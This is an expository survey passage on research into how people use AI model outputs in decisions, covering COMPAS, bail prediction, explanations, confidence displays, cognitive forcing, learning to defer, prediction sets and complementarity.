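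Dietvorst's participants had also seen an algorithm make errors, but they had to decide whether to let it do the forecasting without knowing which forecasts would be wrong. Someone who sees a classifier's answer "cat" can check it against the picture, reject it if it's wrong, and still use the classifier for the next picture.

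## What drove the renewed interest

The experiment with distorted pictures of cats and clocks was one of many. From about 2016, computer scientists, economists and psychologists turned to studying what people do with a model's output, and by 2021 they were publishing on it much faster than earlier researchers ever had.

### How fast the research grew

Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, searched Google Scholar for the phrase "trust in AI":

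| Years | Results | Results per year |
|---|---|---|
| All years to 2017 | 157 | |
| 2018–2020 | 1,140 | 380 |
| 2021–2023 | 7,310 | 2,437 |

In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched for "human-AI decision making" and also found dramatic growth in the five years to 2021.

Some of this growth is only a change of vocabulary. Skitka and Mosier wrote about "automated aids" in 1999, and someone running the same experiment in 2021 would probably have called the aid an AI. Searches also return many irrelevant papers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) kept 22 of the 729 results for the years since 2018, because it included only experiments that measured whether people followed AI when they should. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) kept 105 of 3,770.

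A hand-checked collection of articles is better evidence than the phrase count. Benk and colleagues screened about 15,000 articles and kept 1,156, published between 2000 and 2023, that had measured people's trust in an AI system. The number published each year grew steadily from 2011 to 2018 and jumped in 2021, but growth slowed in 2022 and 2023. So the increase was real, though less steep than in the phrase count. The evidence for later years is thinner, but most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis kept appeared between 2023 and 2025, so at least this branch of the research was still active.

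AI research as a whole was also growing. *Oil & Water?* (2024) found that nearly 9% of the 2022 papers it classified engaged with AI, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that publication sped up after 2015 in all five subfields it covers. A sixfold rise in three years is probably faster than the overall growth in AI research. But these counts don't show what share of AI research dealt with people's decisions, or why researchers took up the subject. The timing of events and the content of the studies are more useful for explaining their interest.

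### More accurate models

Lai and colleagues call the growing capacity of AI models an important reason for the interest. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, can work directly from an image or a text instead of the written scores that Meehl's formulas needed. Models could therefore help with tasks that no formula had been able to handle, such as interpreting a chest X-ray. They were good enough to consult but still made enough mistakes that somebody had to check them.

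Most of the experiments didn't use deep learning. Lai and colleagues list about 36 papers whose participants saw the output of simpler models, such as linear regressions and decision trees, and about 20 that used deep learning. In another 11, researchers made up the output. When a case consists of a few facts, such as a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, a simple model can be about as accurate as a deep one. Many participants in 2019 therefore saw the same kind of weighted sum that Goldberg and the Weather Service had used around 1970. Better models help explain why the question seemed urgent much more than they explain what researchers chose to test.

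### The COMPAS investigation

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had faced new charges within two years. About 45% of the black defendants who didn't reoffend had a medium or high score, compared with about 23% of the white defendants who didn't reoffend. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

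Both statements can be true of the same score. Here are two invented groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk people who reoffended | 30 | 12 |
| Rated low-risk | 50 | 80 |
| Low-risk people who reoffended | 15 | 24 |
| People who did not reoffend | 55 | 64 |
| Share of them rated high-risk | 36% | 12.5% |

In both groups, 60% of the people rated high-risk reoffended and 30% of those rated low-risk did, so the rating means the same thing in each. Yet among people who did not reoffend, those in group A were nearly three times as likely as those in the other group to have a high rating. Statisticians and computer scientists soon proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't both mean the same thing in each group and give people who don't reoffend the same chance of a high rating.

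That dispute drew many computer scientists to the subject, but the data ProPublica put online made a more lasting contribution to research on decisions. Burgess had needed a governor's commission to get his 3,000 cases. With ProPublica's data, anyone could show a participant a real defendant's record, add a model's prediction, and compare the participant's answer with what the defendant went on to do.

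In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the data to compare COMPAS's predictions with those of people recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend, without seeing a COMPAS score. On average they were right about 62% of the time, and the majority vote of a group of 20 was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right in 65% of the same cases. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which is consistent with Dawes's work on simple formulas.

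### Economists and the bail decision

Economists instead came to the subject by asking how much better judges' decisions could be. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and two colleagues studied judges in New York City who decided whether to release defendants before trial. They trained a model on past cases to predict crime, which in this study mainly meant failing to appear in court. They estimated that releasing defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

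As in the Pennsylvania parole study, nobody knew what the people who stayed locked up would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, which they could do because the court assigned cases more or less at random.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The outcomes of all 90 are known. Researchers use the model to pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 and treat them as if they had been jailed. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of these 80 failed to appear in court than of the strict judge's 80, the model was better than the strict judge at choosing the additional 10 defendants to jail.

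Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and it outperformed the judges. Goldberg had found the same with psychologists almost fifty years earlier.

The judges in this study never saw a prediction, so the study couldn't show how they would have used one. But it estimated that the possible benefit was large, which gave other researchers a reason to find out. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists seven comparisons of people with algorithms and eight studies of people using them, all from 2017 or later.

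### Explanations that needed an audience

Deep learning models are hard to interpret, so computer scientists developed methods for explaining their predictions. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the 2016 paper "Why Should I Trust You?"

Suppose a model predicts that a loan applicant will default. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum that reproduces those predictions for applicants very similar to this one. The weights might show that missed payments counted most against the applicant. Goldberg did something close to this with psychologists' ratings, but he wanted to replace the psychologists with the simpler model. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help a person decide whether to believe the complicated one.

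A programmer can check by computer whether the weighted sum matches the model, and Lai and colleagues note that such approximations may be unfaithful to it. But testing whether an explanation helps anyone make a better decision requires experiments with people, so the computer scientists who invented explanations had to start running them. Some were not well prepared to do so. Benk and colleagues point out that Ribeiro and colleagues never defined trust. Ribeiro's team asked participants whether they would trust a prediction, or recorded which of several models they chose.

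In May 2023 the LIME paper had 9,120 citations, while the next most cited article in Benk and colleagues' collection had 700. Most of the LIME citations presumably come from technical papers rather than studies of people. Still, the demand for explanations led computer scientists to take up a question about human judgement that few of them had asked before.

### Cheap participants and ready-made data

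Experiments also became much cheaper. On websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a researcher can quickly recruit hundreds of people for a dollar or two each. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) found 97 papers up to November 2023 that had used such crowdworkers to study decisions with AI. In one, participants received a flat $2.50, and in another they received $1 for taking part and up to $1 more for accurate forecasts.

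The experiments in *From Text to Trust* (2025) show how quickly and cheaply researchers can collect decisions online. The final data came from 844 people on Prolific, who each made 15 predictions in about nine minutes. They received $1.20, plus another dollar if they were right more than 85% of the time. That comes to 12,660 decisions for between $1,000 and $1,900, before Prolific's fees and any payments to people whose data the researchers excluded. The eight-hospital trial of the Leeds program needed hundreds of doctors to collect a similar number of cases.

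Studies with crowdworkers need a task that people can attempt in a few minutes, usually without training, and a public dataset that records how each case turned out. Predicting recidivism meets both conditions, as does predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, for which the lending company Lending Club supplied data. Medical diagnosis usually requires training that crowdworkers lack. Hiring lacks a suitable public dataset, and Lai and colleagues found little research on it despite public worry about AI in recruitment.

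Predicting income is the clearest case of researchers choosing a task because the data was available. Participants read a person's profile and say whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, a decision few people ever have to make at work. The task comes from a popular machine-learning dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, that divides people at $50,000, which would be more than $100,000 today.

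These tasks became standard but did not take over the whole field. Recidivism was the most common task that Lai and colleagues found, but only 11 of their more than 80 papers used it or the related task of predicting what a defendant would do on bail. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) still calls income, recidivism and dating prediction widely used tasks. Its experiments used all three, adjusted so that unaided people would be right 60% to 70% of the time, which left room for a model to help.

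The method also influenced which questions researchers studied. Short tasks with two possible answers suit studies of whether someone accepts or rejects a recommendation, and this became the usual subject. They are much less suited to studying how a doctor plans treatment over several days. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on laypeople and seven simulated the AI. A standard task makes experiments easier to compare, but a judge may not treat a risk score the way a crowdworker does.

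### Laws that keep a person in the decision

In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's investigation, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but couldn't let a score determine the sentence. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Rules like these replace full automation with model-assisted human decisions, whether or not the person improves the result.

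Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

These requirements don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the delay for Annex III is 16 months and that the duty of human oversight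 hasn't changed.

The research was already under way when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but the Act has made the results matter more. Legislators who require human oversight assume that the overseer will catch the system's mistakes, and the pilots who shut down engines because of a false fire message are a reason to doubt this. In 2022, Ben Green made a similar objection to oversight policies for government algorithms. Fanfani, Ipsaro Palesi and Nesi (2026), in *Human-Centered AI for Decision Support Systems*, summarise his proposal as a shift from relying on individual overseers to making institutions responsible.

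### Language models at work

Publications rose sharply before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so language models didn't cause the rise either, but they did make advice from a model an ordinary part of office work. Fanfani and colleagues cite a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 82% of organisations in North America and 80% in Europe used AI of some kind.

Language models also offer a different kind of help, because a person can ask one for the case against its own suggestion instead of just accepting or rejecting a risk score. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe recent prototypes that help users weigh several options instead of recommending one. They take these as a sign that researchers should study more than whether people follow advice. Standard experiments have been slow to reflect this change. In *From Text to Trust*, a language model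 assisted participants, but they were still predicting income and recidivism.

### Whether it was a revival

Research continued throughout this period, although "revival" suggests that it had stopped. The journal *Decision Support Systems* has appeared since 1985, as Guan, Merigó and Beydoun (2025) record in *40 years of Decision Support Systems*. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Decision-making* covers 799 articles from 1971 to 2023. Weather services kept comparing forecasters' predictions with the guidance they were given, and Liu and colleagues reviewed tools for abdominal pain in 2006.

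Researchers new to the field still drew on some of this earlier work. About a quarter of the articles in Benk and colleagues' collection cite Lee and See's 2004 paper on trust in automation, and a tenth cite Parasuraman and Riley. Those two papers were the most cited in every period. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) starts from earlier reviews of automation bias in older computer systems and extends the subject to AI.

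The people doing the research changed. Technology-focused fields such as computer science and robotics produced 58% of the articles Benk and colleagues reviewed. Human factors produced 3%, although most of the works those articles cite most often came from that field. The search excluded traditional automation, which lowers the human factors share, but the gap is too large for this to be the whole explanation. The renewed interest is better described as the arrival of a large new group of researchers, who brought their own methods and borrowed some ideas from a smaller group that had kept working on the subject.

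Several practices that looked new had older counterparts. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, identify three common forms of AI assistance in papers from 2018 to 2021. In one, people see the model's recommendation immediately, often with its confidence. Weather forecasters had received this kind of assistance since 1972, because a model's rain probabilities also express its confidence. In another, people answer first and then see the recommendation, as in earlier experiments on advice-taking. Only the third, which shows which facts most affect the model's answer but hides the answer itself, has no obvious counterpart in the older research. Explanations themselves were not new, since MYCIN could list the rules behind its advice when a doctor asked why.

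The new developments were models that could work from raw images and text, explanations for models that nobody had written as rules, and the ability to test many versions of a display on hundreds of people within days. A hospital in 1980 would have found it very hard to test six versions of the Leeds program on its doctors.

Newer research also borrowed selectively from earlier work. The ten works cited most in the articles Benk and colleagues collected include none on weather forecasting or computer-aided diagnosis, though a collection about trust would be less likely to cite them. The forecasting research offered evidence from longer use. The western forecasters had months to learn how far to trust MOS, while the participants in *From Text to Trust* had about nine minutes. Raees and Papangelis report that researchers have seldom studied how people's reliance on AI develops.

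## Designing models to complement people

Many of the computer scientists who took up the subject hoped for complementarity, and they had good reason to think it possible because people and models use different information and make different mistakes. *Man and machine* points out that a judge may notice unrecorded details of a case, while a formula may apply the recorded facts more consistently. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, always knowing whether to trust the person or the model would have raised accuracy from the model's 80% to 95%.

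*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared a model's answers with those of people working alone. On two of three tasks, the model got some questions wrong that most people found easy and got others right that most people found hard.

The difficulty is that the person has to know which answer to trust in each case. Some researchers tried to help by changing what the person sees. Others trained models to account for the person's errors, or limited the person's options.

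### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to show when a model's answer is based on a bad reason. If a model labels a hotel review fake because it contains an ordinary word such as "lobby", a reader can see that the reason is weak and rely on her own judgement.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested explanations on hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half invented by paid writers. Their model added up weights for the words in a review and was right about 87% of the time. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each:

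| What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer, with the most important words highlighted | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting seems to have helped a lot, but mostly because people followed the model more often. Participants who saw the highlights followed its answer on 78.7% of reviews and judged 72.5% of all reviews correctly. If they had followed the model equally often but chosen at random when to do so, they would have judged about 71% correctly. From these figures, we can infer that they followed the model about 79% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong.

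Even meaningless details made people follow the model more. When Lai and Tan highlighted random words in the reviews, participants followed the model's answer on 73.4% of them, significantly more often than people who saw no highlights. Participants also followed the model more when told it was only 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. That effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant being right 5 times out of 10.

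Bansal and colleagues noticed that nearly all earlier experiments had used models much more accurate than the participants. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the model will improve their score. The team therefore picked questions on which the model and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Those judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they were right more than 90% of the time, which they couldn't achieve by copying the model.

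Bansal and colleagues observed complementarity on all three tasks, meaning that people working with the model were more accurate than either alone. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%, while people who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any task, and people who also saw highlighted words in the beer reviews were right 88% of the time. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

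Explanations had this effect because they gave reasons for the model's answer whether or not it was correct. Suppose a review praises a beer's colour but ends by calling it undrinkable. If the model classifies the review as positive, the highlights will fall on the praise, and the reader may not read the ending. For the law questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone. Participants who saw a wrong recommendation therefore also saw a competent argument for it.

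On the book reviews, explaining the model's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes for themselves, so they may have learned to be wary of the model.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving reasons for both answers when the model's confidence was below its median. For the reviews, that half contained 7 of the model's 8 errors, but also 18 correct answers. People followed the model less often there, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting all of these answers more would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

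*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine papers, counting displays of a model's confidence as explanations. People given a model's answer and an explanation did better than people working alone by 0.59 standard deviations, and better than people given just the answer by 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the answer. Results varied so much across the studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from a clear harm to a clear benefit.

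### Displayed confidence

A confidence score is a more direct guide to when to trust a model. If a model is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence and 55% of the time when it reports 55%, a person can follow it in the first case and use her own judgement in the second.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this by asking each of 72 participants to predict whether 40 people earned more than $50,000. After each prediction, participants saw some information about the model and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. The researchers included equal numbers of cases at five levels of model confidence, from barely above 50% to nearly 100%.

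When people could see the model's confidence scores, they switched to its prediction more often if its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, they switched about equally often at every confidence level. But seeing the scores did not make their final predictions significantly more accurate.

The model was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%, and the model was more accurate at every level of its own confidence. People usually agreed with the model already when its confidence was high, and the cases where its confidence was low were hard for people too. If a model is right on 55% of such cases and a person on 52%, the person loses accuracy by relying on her own judgment, even though she is right to doubt the model.

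Zhang and colleagues tried to give half the participants an advantage over the model by training a second model without data on marital status and telling those participants about the omission. But the omission only reduced the model's accuracy from 84% to 83% in a separate test, so the participants' extra information could help them very little. In the experiment with distorted pictures, by contrast, participants gained even from a classifier that was less accurate than they were, so it must have been right about many pictures they got wrong. Confidence scores can help a person use such differences, but only if the person and the model already make different mistakes.

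The same researchers gave nine other people explanations instead of confidence scores. They found no benefit, but nine people are too few to rule one out.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine each explanation. People may form a general impression of the system's competence and take the presence of an explanation as a good sign, which would account for the effect of Lai and Tan's random highlights. Buçinca and colleagues adapted cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where doctors sometimes use checklists or pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis.

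They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The results for choosing the ingredient to remove were:

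| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people who had no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because people who had to think first also followed fewer correct suggestions. Judging from the figures, their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Copying every suggestion would have been right 75% of the time, so people did not come close to complementarity with or without cognitive forcing.

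Cognitive forcing is therefore most useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. People's dislike of it is also an obstacle. Participants found the versions that used it more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Cognitive forcing also helped people more if they enjoyed mental effort.

### Risk scores shown to lay judges

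Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied how people use risk scores like those in courts. They asked 554 crowdworkers to estimate the chance that defendants released before trial would miss court or be arrested again. Each participant assessed 25 real defendants, and some also saw a risk score based on age, type of offence and criminal history.

The researchers paid participants according to 1 minus the Brier score, so higher was better. People without the model's score averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the model's score alone averaged 0.807. The model's score improved people's predictions, but they still did worse than it did alone, so there was augmentation without complementarity. Participants who had the model's score moved about 61% of the way towards it from what people without it had predicted. The few who said they had followed it completely did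 best, and people who felt more confident in their predictions tended to do slightly worse.

One likely reason is double counting, which also made the Leeds program's probabilities too high. A participant who saw several previous convictions might estimate a risk higher than the score, although the score already took those convictions into account.

The double counting affected black defendants more, since they had more previous arrests and convictions on average. Participants' predictions were higher than the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. When the score was higher than their unaided estimates, participants also moved their predictions further toward it for black defendants (68% of the way, against 54% for white defendants). The score didn't use race. A court that checked only the formula for bias would miss any bias in how judges use it.

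In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a score to 1,156 people assessing defendants and 732 assessing loans. Asking people to make their own prediction before they saw the score worked best on both tasks. Showing the score alone, filling it in as the default answer or explaining it also worked better than showing no score. Telling people the outcome after each prediction did not reliably help. In every version, people failed to judge their own accuracy or the score's.

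These participants were crowdworkers, and judges may behave differently. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring its courts to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions. The assessment recommended releasing 90% of defendants immediately without bail money, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back. More recent evidence reviewed in *Man and machine* suggests that risk scores have had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. A display that discourages over-reliance is unlikely to help where judges already mostly disregard the score.

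### Models that pass cases to a person

With all these displays, the person must still decide when to trust the model, and people seem to do this badly. In learning to defer, the model instead selects which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person.

A developer needs past cases with known outcomes and a record of what the person decided. For each case, the training procedure counts this loss:

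loss = (1 − *r*) · (1 if the model is wrong, otherwise 0) + *r* · (1 if the person is wrong, otherwise 0)

Here *r* is 1 if the model passes the case to a person and 0 if it decides the case itself. The average loss is lowest when the model passes on the cases where the person is less likely to be wrong than the model. Training the model to minimise this loss also changes what it learns, because its errors on the cases it passes on don't add to the loss.

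Suppose a radiologist and a model have to read 100 blurred scans and 100 sharp ones. The radiologist does better on the blurred scans because she can also examine the patient. With invented numbers of correct readings, the developer has two possible models:

| | Blurred scans | Sharp scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Model A alone | 75 | 85 | 160 |
| Model B alone | 55 | 95 | 150 |
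| Radiologist reads blurred, model A reads sharp | 80 | 85 | 165 |
| Radiologist reads blurred, model B reads sharp | 80 | 95 | 175 |

The model that is most accurate alone does not always make the fewest errors when paired with a person. Ordinary training would favour model A, which makes 40 errors alone, over model B, which makes 50. Training that also counts the radiologist's errors would favour model B, because it and the radiologist together make 25 errors, while model A and the radiologist make 35. Model B is bad at blurred scans, but the radiologist reads those.

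A training program can't easily minimise a count of errors, since a tiny change in the model usually leaves the count the same. In 2020 the computer scientists Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a smooth substitute that a program can reduce step by step. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the substitute divides cases between the model and the person in the same way as minimising the count would.

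The approach depends on the person's error rate staying roughly the same. If a new radiologist is worse at blurred scans than her predecessor, the model will send her the wrong cases. The division of labour may itself change her skill, since someone who never reads sharp scans will get out of practice at them, as Bainbridge warned. Learning to defer also means that nobody reviews the cases the model decides itself, and the law may require human review.

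### Narrowing the choices

A prediction set keeps the person in every decision but limits her options. The model gives a short list of answers instead of a single one, and she must choose from it. The list is longer when the model's prediction is less certain.

A developer can build such lists with a method called conformal prediction. She takes past cases that the model did not learn from and finds a cut-off score that the right answer exceeds in, say, 95% of them. For a new case, the list contains every answer that scores above the cut-off. If the new cases resemble the old ones, about 95% of the lists will contain the right answer.

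The person's accuracy is the share of lists that contain the right answer multiplied by how often she finds it when it is there. Here is an invented example with ten possible answers:

| List | Contains the right answer | Person finds it if it is there | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten answers | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 95% | 85% | 81% |
| Short | 80% | 92% | 74% |
| The model's top answer only | 75% | 100% | 75% |

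The medium list does better than either the person or the model alone. It works because the person is good at choosing among the few answers that the model rates as plausible, and she doesn't have to know when to trust the model. But she can't use what she knows if it favors an answer that isn't on the list. If she knows about Professor Glotz's broken leg and "stays at home" isn't an option, she will be wrong.

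*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from single predictions to a series of actions. In the study, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 squares, and at each step the player put out the fire in one burning square while fire in the others could spread. An AI trained on the game scored every burning square, and the system let the player choose only among squares that scored close to the best one.

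A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how close the score had to be. Near 0, the player usually had to take the AI's first choice, and at 1 she could choose any burning square. Since the range runs from almost no freedom to complete freedom, the best setting should do at least about as well as the AI or the person alone. An algorithm can look for it by testing points across the range, dropping the parts that do badly and testing more points in the rest.

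The best setting was around 0.1, which let players choose only among squares the AI rated almost equally. Their average reward, which was higher when fewer squares caught fire, was about 30% better than when they played freely and 2.3% better than the AI's. By contrast, most of the displays of 2018 to 2021 helped people but did not enable them to outperform a model more accurate than they were.

The margin over the AI is small, and it may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose the setting after seeing results for dozens of settings. The game was also simple and had fixed rules. In a real fire, a commander may know that a road is closed or that people are trapped, and she would need a way to override the list.

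Sivaraman and colleagues instead leave the decision open. They argue that models are usually most accurate in straightforward cases, where experts need the least help. In their study, 25 doctors thought aloud while using prototype tools to decide how to treat complex cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The prototypes could point out what was unusual about a patient, show what other doctors had done, or estimate the risks of a plan the doctor was considering, rather than only recommend a treatment.

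Doctors in the study used different kinds of information in different ways, for instance to resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. They valued information more when it was new to them. This explains why an expert might ignore an accurate recommendation, but hearing doctors think aloud can't establish whether their patients would have done better.

### Giving people a chance to learn

Most of these designs try to improve decisions without making the person any better at using the model. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this neglects one of the best opportunities for improvement. They re-examined 74 experiments from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The typical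 experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 included a version in which participants were told which answers had been right.

Feedback seems to matter most when people also see explanations. The following figures compare people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, in standard deviations:

| Experiments with explanations | Difference | 95% interval |
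|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

This qualifies the earlier conclusion that explanations don't help. Someone who sees a highlighted phrase and then learns that the model was wrong can discover which kinds of reasons to distrust. If she never learns the outcome, she can only judge whether the reason sounds convincing, which is how explanations misled people.

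The evidence is still weak. The result with feedback rests on 24 of the 370 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 experiments tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, so the experiments that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

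Green and Chen had run such an experiment in 2019, without explanations, and feedback did not reliably help. This is probably because individual outcomes are weak evidence about a probability. If 40 defendants each have a 30% chance of violating the terms of their release, between 6 and 18 of them will usually do so. A participant who saw 16 violations couldn't tell whether the score was too low or the number was high by chance.

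Berger and colleagues likewise expect feedback to help less when outcomes are noisy or arrive late. Whether a beer review is positive depends much less on chance, so a participant can learn from a few dozen answers. People who work with probabilities need far more cases, which the western weather forecasters had.

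## Whether people with models outperform either alone

Complementarity requires that the person have information the model lacks or interpret the same facts better in some cases. The person must also use that advantage without discarding the information in the model's predictions.

People and models can do better together when they differ in information or in capability, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*. A radiologist who has talked to the patient has information that a model reading only the X-ray lacks. Even with the same X-ray, she and the model may make different mistakes. To test the effect of different information, Hemmer and colleagues had people and a model estimate the value of houses, and showed a photograph of each house only to the people. To test the effect of different capabilities, they had people and models classify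 the same images. In both experiments, people with the model did better than either alone.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much two independent sources can add to each other. In it, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a model each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, the doctor flags 70 who are ill and 999 who aren't, so a patient she flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. The same is true of the model. If their errors are unrelated, both will flag 49 people who are ill and about 10 who aren't, so a patient flagged by both has an 83% chance of being ill, which might justify a risky treatment that one flag alone would not.

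### Evidence counted twice

If the model reads the same X-ray as the doctor and flags exactly the same people, its agreement adds no information, and the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes it for an independent second opinion will put the chance at 83% and will treat about 14 healthy people for every one who is ill. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. The same kind of double counting probably affected the Leeds program and Green and Chen's participants.

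Amin and colleagues split the effect of a model's help into two parts:

improvement over the person alone = value of the model's added information − cost of the person's distortion

The first part is how much a perfect user would gain from seeing the model's output in addition to what the person already knows. The second is how far the person's actual decisions fall short of the perfect user's. If the score is the squared error, this shortfall is the average squared gap between the person's estimate and the perfect user's. When the shortfall exceeds the gain, the person does worse with the model than without it.

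In a small example based on their formulas, a woman estimates a quantity by averaging four independent clues, each with an expected squared error of 1, so her estimate has an expected squared error of 0.250. The model also averages clues, some of which she already has. She weights each estimate by the number of clues behind it, which would be right if the two estimates had no clues in common.

| Clues the model uses | Clues she already has | Model alone | Person with the model | Perfect use of both |
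|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.167 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.077 |

The first model uses only two pieces of information, both of which she already had, and she does worse with it than without it because she gives them too much weight. With the second model, she does better than either she or the model does alone. The third model is so accurate that her input makes the result slightly worse, even though she still has one piece of information that the model lacks.

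Amin and colleagues prove that even a weak model helps people who make this mistake if those people already have less than half of the model's information. If they have more than half, a weak model does harm, and only a stronger one can help. Amin and colleagues also conclude that the model alone will eventually do best if models keep improving and people don't get better at using them.

That conclusion holds only if the model keeps gaining information. If the model in the second row can never get more than its four clues, the woman will keep improving on it. The analysis also assumes that people working alone make perfect use of what they know. Goldberg's psychologists didn't, because they were inconsistent. A model can therefore help such people even when it has no information they lack.

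### Measuring unused information

Before pairing a person with a model, researchers can determine whether each has useful information that the other lacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much a perfect decision-maker who already had the person's decisions would gain from also having the model's output.

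Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and it rains on half the days. Someone who knows only her forecasts can't expect a Brier score better than 0.25. A model gives an 80% chance on half the days and 20% on the rest, and it rains as often as the model predicts. Someone who knows both sets of forecasts can expect a score of 0.16, so the model adds 0.09 of information to her forecasts. Her forecasts add zero to the model's because they are the same every day.

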